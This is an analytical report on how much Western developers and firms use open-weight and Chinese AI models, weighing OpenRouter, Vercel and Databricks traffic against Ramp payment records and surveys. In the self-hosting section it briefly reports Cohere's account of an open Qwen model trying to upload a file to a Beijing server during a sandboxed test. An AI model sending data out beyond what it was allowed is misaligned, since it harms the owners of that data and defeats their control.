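# How much Western developers use open-weight and Chinese AI models

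## What open-weight and Chinese models are, and how developers reach them

Software developers who build on AI can rent a closed model, which stays on servers its maker controls or licenses, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, and the evidence on how much Western developers use them conflicts. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that by mid-November 2026 Chinese models had led the traffic ranking of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, for 29 weeks in a row. But *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates from a survey that open-weight models from all countries account for only about 4% of American enterprises' spending on models. Menlo is a venture capital firm and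 an investor in Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models.

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. With a closed model, outsiders can only send text in and get text back. Programs do this through an API, an interface that carries a developer's requests to the model and measures usage for billing. Usage is counted in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

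"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licence terms also vary. DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers, released its V4.1-Flash model under the MIT License, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Other licences restrict what a business may do with a model, as Gillin (2026) tells corporate buyers in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Many surveys and news reports, including Menlo's, use "open source" to mean open-weight.

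In this report, a model is Chinese if a company based in China trained it, wherever it runs. A copy on a server in Virginia is still Chinese, even if no request to it leaves the United States.

Most Chinese models have open weights, but some don't, and American and European companies also release open-weight models. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, and compared it in a table with three others: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Large 4 from the French company Mistral (Amazon, 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights, as it had done for earlier flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Some models become open-weight only after they are announced. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November.

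### The main Chinese developers

Seven companies account for most of the Chinese models that appear in Western usage data. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion parameters, is the largest and highest-scoring of these models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as the company's flagship, now available for independent deployment. DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, last updated on 17 October, according to the company's release list (DeepSeek, 2026). In September, DeepSeek began redirecting requests for its older V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026).

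Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM series, now at GLM-5.3. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which includes more than 460 open models and the closed Qwen4-Max. Xiaomi, better known for phones, makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook on an independent ranking in October, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. MiniMax, in Shanghai, announced a new model in August and said it planned to release the weights, according to Zhang (2026), *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, had one of the five busiest models on OpenRouter in July, all of them Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

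### How far behind the closed models they are

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Points on such an index mean little by themselves, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts the gap into days by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. For Kimi that was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

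There is little sign that the gap is closing. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own capability index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for early 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release have ranged from about two to six months since 2024, with no obvious trend. However, models three or four months behind can now do more work than they could in the past.

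The average also covers very different gaps on different tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon's table has Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, at 77.9 to 75.2, but on Terminal-Bench Science Kimi scores 35.7 and Fable 70.2. On Amazon's internal set of very long tasks, Ergo has the best open-weight score, 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and had a product to launch, but that gives little reason to doubt results that make the product look weak. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model but still half a year or more behind. A developer may therefore notice no gap in ordinary coding work but will notice a large one when they want an agent to work alone on a long project.

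Before 2025 the default open-weight model was Llama, from the American company Meta. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind the leading closed models by Raschka's measure. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. According to *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026), R1 shook the American technology industry by performing about as well as American models at a much lower cost. But by Raschka's measure it was 130 days behind, further than Llama 3.1 had been, which suggests that the shock had more to do with R1's price and Chinese origin than with a narrowing gap. It's also unclear how much R1 changed what developers did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that no one used it for economically valuable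 work. That is surely too sweeping, but the paper has a case for dating the real breakout to the summer of 2026. By then Llama had faded, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

### Six routes to a model

Once a model's weights are public, many companies besides the one that trained it can run it. For example, Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can rent Amazon's open-weight model Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud model service, use it in Amazon's coding tool Kiro, or download it and run it on their own machines. Developers can reach a Chinese model by six routes, and the route they choose determines whether any data go to China, who earns the money, and which statistics include the use.

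| Route | Where the data go | Who gets the money | Where the use can show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer's own API | The Chinese company's servers | The Chinese company | Its own figures; company payment records; surveys |
| American cloud | The cloud company's data centres | The cloud company | Surveys; the cloud's own figures; payment records only as part of a general cloud bill |
| Model-serving platform | The platform's servers | The platform | The platform's own figures; payment records, under the platform's name; surveys |
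| Router or gateway | Through the router or gateway to whichever company runs the model | That company, often with a fee to the intermediary | Router rankings and gateway reports, model by model |
| Self-hosting | Hardware the user owns or rents | Whoever sells or rents out the hardware | Download counts; surveys |
| Finished product built on the model | The product's maker and whoever hosts the model for it | The product's maker | Payment records and surveys, under the product's name |

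The model developer's own API is the simplest route and, for a model like Qwen4-Max, the main one. Alibaba sells it at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. This route is limited by the model developer's computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights, which Moonshot did later that month, lets other companies run the model in their data centres. That gives a model developer short of computing power a commercial reason to publish its weights.

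Those other companies include the big clouds and the model-serving platforms, which run mostly open-weight models on their own servers for a fee. The largest platforms are now sizable businesses. Cloutier and colleagues put the American platform Fireworks AI at more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. A developer who uses Kimi through one of these companies sends nothing to Moonshot. Hosts also don't have to pay DeepSeek to run its V4.1-Flash under the MIT License.

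This makes some headlines misleading. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, reported that 89% of American companies' open-source model bill is "paid to Chinese AI". The figure, from Menlo's survey, is the share of open-weight spending that goes on Chinese models. If a company in Ohio rents Kimi from an American host, the money goes first to that host but still counts towards the 89%.

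A router such as OpenRouter gives a developer one account and one bill for hundreds of models, and usually passes each request to another company that runs the chosen model. That company might be DeepSeek itself or an American platform, so knowing that a request went through a router doesn't show which country it ended up in. Stripe, the payments company, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion. A gateway, such as Databricks' Unity Gateway or Vercel's AI Gateway, is software that a company, or the provider hosting its applications, uses to send and control requests to models. Routers and gateways log the name of the model behind every request, and several of their operators publish figures from these logs, which is why those figures dominate the public discussion.

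Self-hosting leaves the fewest traces. A developer downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than 3 million models and that Nvidia bought in September. The developer then runs the model with free software. SGLang and vLLM are the most popular tools for this, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The obstacle is hardware, since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, take up 1.5 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. Smaller models need much less memory but are less capable. In September, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten index points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip twenty-three points below.

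Companies with confidential data often host models themselves so that nothing leaves their machines. Self-hosting keeps the computation on those machines, but a model that can use tools and reach the internet could still send data out, so it needs a firewall. Stan recounts that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

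The last route is the hardest to trace because the user may not know which model is involved. A software company takes an open-weight model as its base model, adapts it by further training (post-training), and sells the result under its own name. Menlo's example, which 观察者网 also highlighted, is Cursor, an American coding tool whose maker built on a Chinese open-weight model and used Fireworks' servers in the training. A subscriber's company records a payment to Cursor, with no reference to China or open weights on the invoice.

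These routes can also overlap. A request can start in a finished product, pass through a gateway and end on a model-serving platform, and each of the three companies may count it. Adding up their figures could therefore count the same tokens more than once, and would still leave out models run on private servers.

### Tokens, money, users and downloads

Even along a single route, "use" can be measured in several ways. A model's token share is its fraction of all the tokens processed in some sample, and its spend share is its fraction of the money paid. Open-weight models are usually cheaper, so their spend share tends to be lower than their token share. The adoption rate is the fraction of users or firms that use a model at all, so a bank that tried DeepSeek on one small project counts as much as a startup that runs everything on it.

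Downloads produce the most lopsided numbers. Developers downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in July that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads over a year. Both reports come from Chinese state media, though the data are from an American company. A bigger problem is that download counts are a poor measure of use, since an automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts, while a single download can serve a company's customers for months. The totals are also worldwide, so they don't isolate Western developers. And they can't be used to compare Alibaba or Meta with Anthropic, because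 closed models can't be downloaded.

Any of these measures can also rise whether or not developers use closed models less. A developer may move existing work from Claude to Kimi, which is displacement, or keep using Claude for that work and use Kimi for tasks that no model did before. Distinguishing between the two requires data that follow the same users over time and cover both kinds of model.

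## The view that developers have already switched

People who believe that developers have already switched to open-weight and Chinese models look at routers and gateways, where developers can change models by editing a name in the code. A programmer at a bank, by contrast, usually works with whichever model the bank has a contract for, through a tool that its security staff have approved. On OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway, open-weight models now process most of the tokens, and the most used of them are Chinese.

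In August, Fortune (2026) called OpenRouter "the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating", a reference to the company that measures American television audiences. It said that American companies on the platform choose Chinese models "workload by workload" because the combination of price and performance is too good to ignore. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, says that developers have liked open-weight models for some time and that businesses are now coming round to them.

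The figures behind these claims come from three American companies, OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks. Each sells access to many models, so it gains if customers believe they should use several, though this is a weaker conflict of interest than owning one of the models. The companies also have logs of what their customers did, which are better evidence than a survey of what managers think their staff are doing.

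### The first large study

The argument had little detailed data behind it until December 2025, when *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Three of its five authors worked for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter may like the publicity, but it has no direct reason to exaggerate how popular DeepSeek is. It charges a flat fee of about 5% on what customers spend, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), so it earns less on each token when they move to cheaper models. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token had dropped by about 60% by June 2026.

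The study used records of billions of requests, but not the text of the requests or answers. Each record gave the time, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens in and out. Most of the analysis covers the thirteen months to the end of November 2025. Token shares here are weekly and count input and output tokens together. The study counted a model as open if its weights were public and as Chinese if its developer was in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, a slightly wider definition than this report's. It located customers by billing address.

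Over the year, closed models from outside China accounted for an average of 70% of the tokens, Chinese open-weight models for 13.0%, and open-weight models from everywhere else for 13.7%. The Chinese models' weekly share rose steeply, from as low as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with most of the growth in the second half of the year. By the end of the period, open-weight models of all origins had about a third of the traffic.

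DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the period, more than Qwen (5.6 trillion) and Meta's Llama (4.0 trillion) combined. But DeepSeek became less dominant over time. In late 2024, two of its models regularly accounted for more than half of open-weight traffic, and a year later no single model had more than a quarter.

Aubakirova and colleagues take the rise in open-weight traffic seriously because traffic jumped when models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and the gains lasted beyond the first few weeks. They infer that customers had put these models into working products, since people trying out a new model would have drifted away. That is reasonable, but the traffic would look the same whether the product was a chatbot with a loyal audience or a company's accounting software.

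The second reason is that most open-weight use tells us little about software developers. More than half of all open-weight tokens went on roleplay, meaning interactive fiction and conversation with invented characters, according to an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts. For Chinese open-weight models, roleplay's share was lower, at about 33%, and programming and technology made up 39%. Among the main Chinese families, programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's tokens, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's.

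Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Closed models still did most of it, with Claude well ahead. At the end of 2025, the study supported a modest version of the view. Developers who could choose freely gave open-weight models a large minority of their traffic but kept most of their coding on closed ones. The study described an open-weight share of roughly 30% as the current equilibrium, with closed models expected to keep the demanding work.

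The equilibrium lasted a few months. By June 2026, Sacra found, Chinese developers alone accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's usage.

### How one platform became the world

Much of the public first saw these figures in a form the study doesn't support. Within a week of the study's release, Shah (2025) reported in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, an article for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, that Chinese open-source models accounted for nearly 30% of all AI use worldwide. The study had reported nearly 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, in some weeks. Shah does give the 13% average several paragraphs below the headline, but also changes "some weeks" to a few months.

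A share of OpenRouter's traffic is very different from a share of global usage. In the post announcing *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put OpenRouter's traffic in late November at more than 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with an average of about 8.6 trillion a day on OpenAI's API in October. So even at a 30% share, Chinese open-weight models would have handled roughly 0.3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, about 3.5% of the volume on OpenAI's API. An estimate of global usage would also have to include ChatGPT, Google's own API and the big clouds.

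Some news outlets have continued to present OpenRouter data as global usage. In June 2026 The News International's *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google's Gemini in global usage* (2026) based its headline on OpenRouter data, although ChatGPT is a consumer app whose traffic doesn't pass through OpenRouter. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) made a similar claim in September. In October Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that "AI models worldwide" had processed 172 trillion tokens in a week, but that figure was OpenRouter's total.

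Someone who holds this view carefully can give up all these headlines without losing much, because the view depends on OpenRouter's customers being free to choose their models, not on OpenRouter being large.

### OpenRouter's traffic in 2026

OpenRouter publishes a running ranking of models by tokens processed, and the Chinese press reports it almost every week.

| Week | All tokens on OpenRouter | Chinese models, as reported | American models, as reported |
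|---|---|---|---|
| To 24 November 2025 | 7.18 trillion | not given | not given |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion |
| 5–11 October 2026 | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion |

The first and last rows come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the September row from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October row from Chu. Traffic grew 29-fold in a year. The number of Chinese models among the nine busiest rose from one, MiniMax M2, in November 2025 to six a year later. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models came out ahead for the thirtieth week in a row, so the run began in the week to 3 May.

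In the last two columns, the November figures cover only the nine busiest models, six of them Chinese and three American. The remaining models handled another 80 trillion tokens, which the totals don't assign to any country. The ratio for the whole platform could therefore be very different from the almost six to one between these columns. But Chinese models processed at least 53% of all tokens on OpenRouter that week, since the top six alone account for that share and any smaller ones would add to it.

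Much of this traffic goes to DeepSeek's models. Two versions of its V4.1-Flash ranked first and second, with 65 trillion and 15.4 trillion tokens, together 38% of all OpenRouter traffic. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Tencent's Hy4 flash came next, with 12.2 trillion and 10.2 trillion. "Flash" is the usual label for a smaller, cheaper version of a model. OpenRouter's customers have adopted cheap Chinese models on a huge scale, but the large and capable Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't among the top four.

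Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, is less troubled by this because the leading open-weight model keeps changing. MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek around the turn of the year, and releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek then changed the order again. Each cluster of releases brought a surge of testing, after which use settled at a higher level than before. On this account, if DeepSeek stumbled, its traffic would probably go to another open-weight model. Tunguz concludes that developers are increasingly willing to send production traffic to such models, though he grants that these are still a fraction of all AI use.

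It is hard to say how small a fraction OpenRouter handles, but it is no longer a niche service. It handles 210 trillion tokens a week, or about 30 trillion a day, which is more than three times what OpenAI's API averaged in October 2025, though OpenAI's traffic has presumably grown a good deal since. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fireworks AI was handling more in August than OpenRouter does now.

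### Where the 58% figure comes from

The weekly totals cover customers worldwide, and more than half of OpenRouter's usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. Among American firms alone, Chinese models accounted for a record 58% of tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-July 2026, according to Fortune. This is probably the most quoted statistic in favour of this view.

The same number had appeared in China a month earlier. On 20 July the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) published *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* ("Nearly 60%, three times the start of the year! American companies' use of Chinese models surges"), a chart with a few lines of text. It put Chinese models' share at about 58%, triple the mid-January level, and said that they had first overtaken American models among these customers in March. It gave a higher share, 63%, for the first week of July. It also reported that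 at the start of 2025 Chinese models had under 10% and American models about 80%. 金融界's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* (2026) carried almost the same text on the morning of 20 July, credited to a third outlet, Gelonghui.

English-language coverage credited the figures to different outlets. On 24 July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) credited Bloomberg with a share of "roughly 60%" and the investment site GuruFocus with the 63% peak. The figures from all four or five outlets come from the same OpenRouter data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

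华尔街见闻 doesn't explain its method, what counts as an American company, how many such companies there are, or whether a few large accounts produce most of the tokens. The December study located customers by billing address. If the July figure does too, "American companies" would mean accounts with an American billing address, including a San Francisco startup whose users are mostly in India.

A second set of OpenRouter figures provides a partial check. Lena Park, writing for the news site Forkast, cites a CNBC investigation of 7 July into what she calls enterprise token volume. Chinese models averaged 4.5% of that volume in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 their share was at least 30% every week, and it reached 46% in the highest week.

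A peak of 46% is hard to reconcile with 63% in the first week of July. CNBC's data may have ended before a sudden jump, or the two reports may have counted different customers. But both show a rise of roughly the same size. Between 2025 and the summer of 2026, American business customers on OpenRouter went from sending Chinese models less than a tenth of their tokens to sending them about half. "About half" is safer to quote than 58%, and it is enough to make the point that holders of this view want to make. It applies only to the United States and can't be used as an estimate for Europe.

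### The gateways

OpenRouter is known for serving hobbyists and small startups, so people who hold this view give more weight to gateways whose traffic comes from finished applications and larger firms. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and web applications, started a monthly index of its AI Gateway in May 2026. The first edition, *AI Gateway production index*, covered tens of trillions of tokens from real applications and agents. It reported that open-weight models were gaining and that customers showed no loyalty to any one open-weight developer. At that point Google led in tokens and Anthropic in spending.

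Usage has changed quickly since then. Vercel's July edition, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), covers June, and its August edition, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), covers July. Kitson (2026) reports on the September edition, which covers August, in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

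| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later revised to 13% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

On 19 October heise online (2026), a German technology news service, reported that the index had passed 70% for the first time. In half a year, open-weight models' share of tokens on this gateway rose from about one in eight to more than two in three. The spending column, which values every request at the developer's list price, has also risen, though from a much lower base.

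According to the notes in the August edition, Vercel's "open-weight" share counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese developers that serve their own models at scale. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Xiaomi, Tencent, Mistral, Meta and every other maker of open-weight models. The four companies' models therefore processed 36% of the tokens on an American gateway in July, and the true open-weight share was presumably higher. If the September edition kept the same rule, those four had a majority by August. However, Vercel sometimes revises its methods, as the two figures for April suggest, so the later numbers may rest on a broader count.

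The summer's growth came first from DeepSeek, which had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April and about a quarter in July, while Google fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Vercel traces the reversal mainly to consumer products such as personal assistants, where developers exchanged one cheap model for another. DeepSeek's share of coding, the gateway's largest use, is stronger evidence that programmers have switched. It processed nearly a third of the tokens there, although Anthropic kept more than four fifths of the spending. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July for long agent tasks, ranked eighth on the whole gateway by the end of the month.

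Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) treats the data from Vercel's gateway as strong evidence that companies now rely on open-weight models in production. Downloads and experiments had long shown that developers were interested in these models, but whether companies would rely on them in production was harder to tell. The paper cites the finding that roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running at least one open-weight model in June. But that means about seven in eight used none, in a month when open-weight models took 29% of all tokens on the gateway. A smaller group of heavy users must have produced most of the open-weight volume, and many of them may not have been large enterprises.

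Databricks's customers are more like ordinary large companies. It sells them software for storing and analysing data, and runs both closed and open-weight AI models for them. It first published its index on 16 November 2026. The index covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Open-weight models' share of the tokens used by these organisations rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November.

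This may be the strongest evidence that businesses are following developers. These are established firms with security reviews and procurement rules, and on Databricks they can pick Claude, GPT or Gemini as easily as GLM or Kimi. Databricks earns money from hosting both closed and open-weight models, but it has promoted the open-weight ones. Twelve days before the index came out, it published an article on the business case for running them on its platform. The open-weight models these firms use also appear to be largely Chinese. The index's breakdown of open-weight traffic names three Chinese developers, Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot, and groups all others under "other".

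However, the 30.9% is a share only of the Unity Gateway traffic that goes to models Databricks hosts. Companies can also use the gateway to pass requests on to outside providers with which they have their own contracts. Databricks's notes under its charts show that the chart comparing open-weight with closed models leaves out this outside traffic, though several other charts in the index include it.

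The effect could be large. Suppose that customers send 100 million tokens to models on Databricks' servers, including 31 million to open-weight models, and another 100 million through the gateway to outside providers. If 90 million of those outside tokens go to closed models, the open-weight share of the total is 41 million out of 200 million, or about 20%. The error could also go the other way if customers used the gateway mostly to reach outside hosts of open-weight models. That seems less likely, since a big company is more likely to have a separate contract with OpenAI or Anthropic than with a host of DeepSeek. No chart in the index shows the open-weight share of hosted and outside traffic combined. One chart divides the combined closed-model traffic by model, and another does the same for open-weight models, but each adds up to 100%, so they can't be used to work out how traffic splits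 between the two groups.

The growth is harder to dismiss. The rise from 7.3% to 30.9% would be misleading only if customers had moved a great deal of closed-model traffic from Databricks' servers to outside providers in under four months, and nothing in the index suggests they did.

Neither Vercel nor Databricks breaks these figures down by customers' countries. Both are American companies with customers abroad, so their data are at best a rough guide to Western use.

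### Why these samples might lead the market

Even combined, these platforms carry a modest share of all AI traffic. Their users matter beyond that share only if the rest of the market is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. People who hold this view have a fairly good argument that it is.

This view starts from how easy it is to switch models. Vercel points out that changing models on its gateway is "a one-line change", and its customers switch often. Among the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. In July, 81% of tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Switching has since become even faster. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports from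 Vercel's data in November that models have a half-life of about six weeks, and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. These customers react to a better or cheaper model within days. A firm with an annual contract and an approved list of suppliers may take a year, so its spending in December 2026 partly reflects the models available in 2025.

On this view, the slower firms will face the same prices. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens in the summer, against $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Park. In September Mozilla put the best open model three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. A company with a small AI bill has little reason to chase such savings, but agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so the bill grows as the company uses more of them. According to Sacra, developers on OpenRouter are already giving easier tasks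 to cheap open-weight models and keeping the expensive models for the rest.

Quality could still keep firms from switching. Databricks built the coding tests in its index from its own engineers' work, so they are closer to what a large company needs than most public benchmarks are. Three open-weight models reached the top ten. DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 each passed 93.1% of the tasks, according to Le Monde Informatique, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 89.1% at an average cost of $1.62 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched Claude's score for five cents per task. On these results alone, a company has good reason to leave Opus but less reason to leave closed models altogether, since GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest good options, is also closed.

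The timing also provides some evidence. Open-weight models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, 29% on Vercel in June 2026, and about 33% of Databricks-hosted traffic in September. One would expect this order if their use were spreading from independent developers to makers of commercial applications and then to large enterprises, with a delay of some months at each stage. But three platforms with different definitions of "open-weight" don't prove a pattern, and their customers differ in more than how quickly they adopt new models. OpenRouter and Vercel may attract people who care more about price than most companies ever will.

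The Databricks series is the best place to watch for an answer. On Vercel the open-weight share rose from 29% to 56% in two months, but among Databricks' customers it levelled off at around 31% after September, while OpenAI was making deep price cuts, according to an analysis by Tunguz reported in Le Monde Informatique. The pause may be temporary, since two months is a short time for big companies and the share on OpenRouter also paused near 30% before rising sharply again. But if the price cuts caused the pause, closed-model companies can slow the shift by charging less, and developers' ability to switch models by changing one line of code helps those companies too.

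## The view that closed American models still hold the market

In a large set of American payment records, more than two in five businesses pay Anthropic, and almost as many pay OpenAI. Roughly one in thirty pays a company that specialises in providing access to open-weight models. People who think Chinese and open-weight models are still marginal in the West rely on purchasing figures like these. They can accept that DeepSeek leads the traffic on OpenRouter, because they regard OpenRouter's customers as unusual. They consider the monthly payments of ordinary insurers and manufacturers a better guide to the models Western companies depend on.

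Some Chinese journalists share this caution. *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, reports OpenRouter's rankings and Menlo's finding that 89% of American open-weight spending goes to Chinese models. It warns that both figures count calls to models rather than money, and that revenue might be distributed very differently. The 89% is in fact a share of spending, but total American spending on open-weight models is small.

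The evidence for this view comes from Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, and from surveys by two venture capital firms, Menlo and a16z. Almost all of it covers American companies.

### What Ramp's payment records cover

Ramp's monthly AI Index tracks how many American businesses pay for AI and whom they pay. Ramp searches the text of billions of its customers' card transactions and invoices for payments to AI companies, and counts a business with such a payment as having adopted AI. The invoices matter because large companies seldom put a big software contract on a card. Invoices make up most of the payment volume in the dataset, which Ramp says covers more than $100 billion of spending a year.

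Ramp argues that surveys can miss AI use when their questions are unclear or when adoption is rising very quickly. Payment records also don't depend on what a manager remembers or is willing to report. But they miss free use, such as an employee's free ChatGPT account or an open-weight model that a company runs on computers it already owns. Because the index measures adoption, it also leaves out how much each business spends.

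Ramp has variously described its sample as more than 30,000, more than 50,000 and more than 85,000 businesses, presumably because it has gained customers. New customers can therefore move the index even if existing customers don't change what they buy. Ramp's customers also chose a fairly young financial technology company to handle their money, so they may be keener on new software than most American firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis seems to have overlooked this when its FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) stated that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, a figure that appears to come from Ramp. A sample of keen adopters doesn't much weaken the view in this section, though, because if even Ramp's customers rarely pay for open-weight models, other American firms probably do so less.

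Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes the monthly updates. The June and July figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, respectively, and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

| Businesses paying | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (share of all businesses) | 42.4% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
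| OpenAI (share of all businesses) | 39.5% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (share of all businesses) | about 3.1% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Model-serving platforms (share of AI-spending businesses only) | 5.8% | 6.1% | not given |

### Model-serving platforms as a stand-in

Ramp counts the businesses that pay what it calls model-serving platforms, which give companies access to hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. It can't count the businesses that use Kimi or GLM, because an invoice usually names a supplier, not a model. Ramp's category is broader than the term as used elsewhere in this report, because it also includes routers such as OpenRouter. Ramp calls the measure an "imperfect proxy".

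Among businesses that spend on AI, the share paying such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July. Fortune saw these numbers as evidence of "at least a minor shift," but noted that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy.

The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the 6.1% in the last row is a share of only the businesses that pay for AI. Kharazian's figures imply that about 55% of all businesses in the sample paid for AI in August, and the July share was probably similar. On that basis, the 6.1% becomes about 3.4% of all businesses, roughly one-thirteenth of Anthropic's 43.5%. Among businesses that pay for AI, Anthropic's share would be about 79%.

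In the same records, the share of all businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone. Model-serving platforms had gained 1.6 points in the six months to July, measured only among the smaller group of businesses that already paid for AI. American companies are evidently willing to try a new supplier, but more of them recently tried SpaceXAI than any route that Ramp associates with open weights.

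The measure can overstate or understate the use of open-weight models. It overstates it when a startup pays OpenRouter only to reach Claude, or when a design agency pays a platform for image generation. The second case may not be rare, since The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* lists fal AI among the growing platforms on which companies run open-weight models, and fal is best known for images and video.

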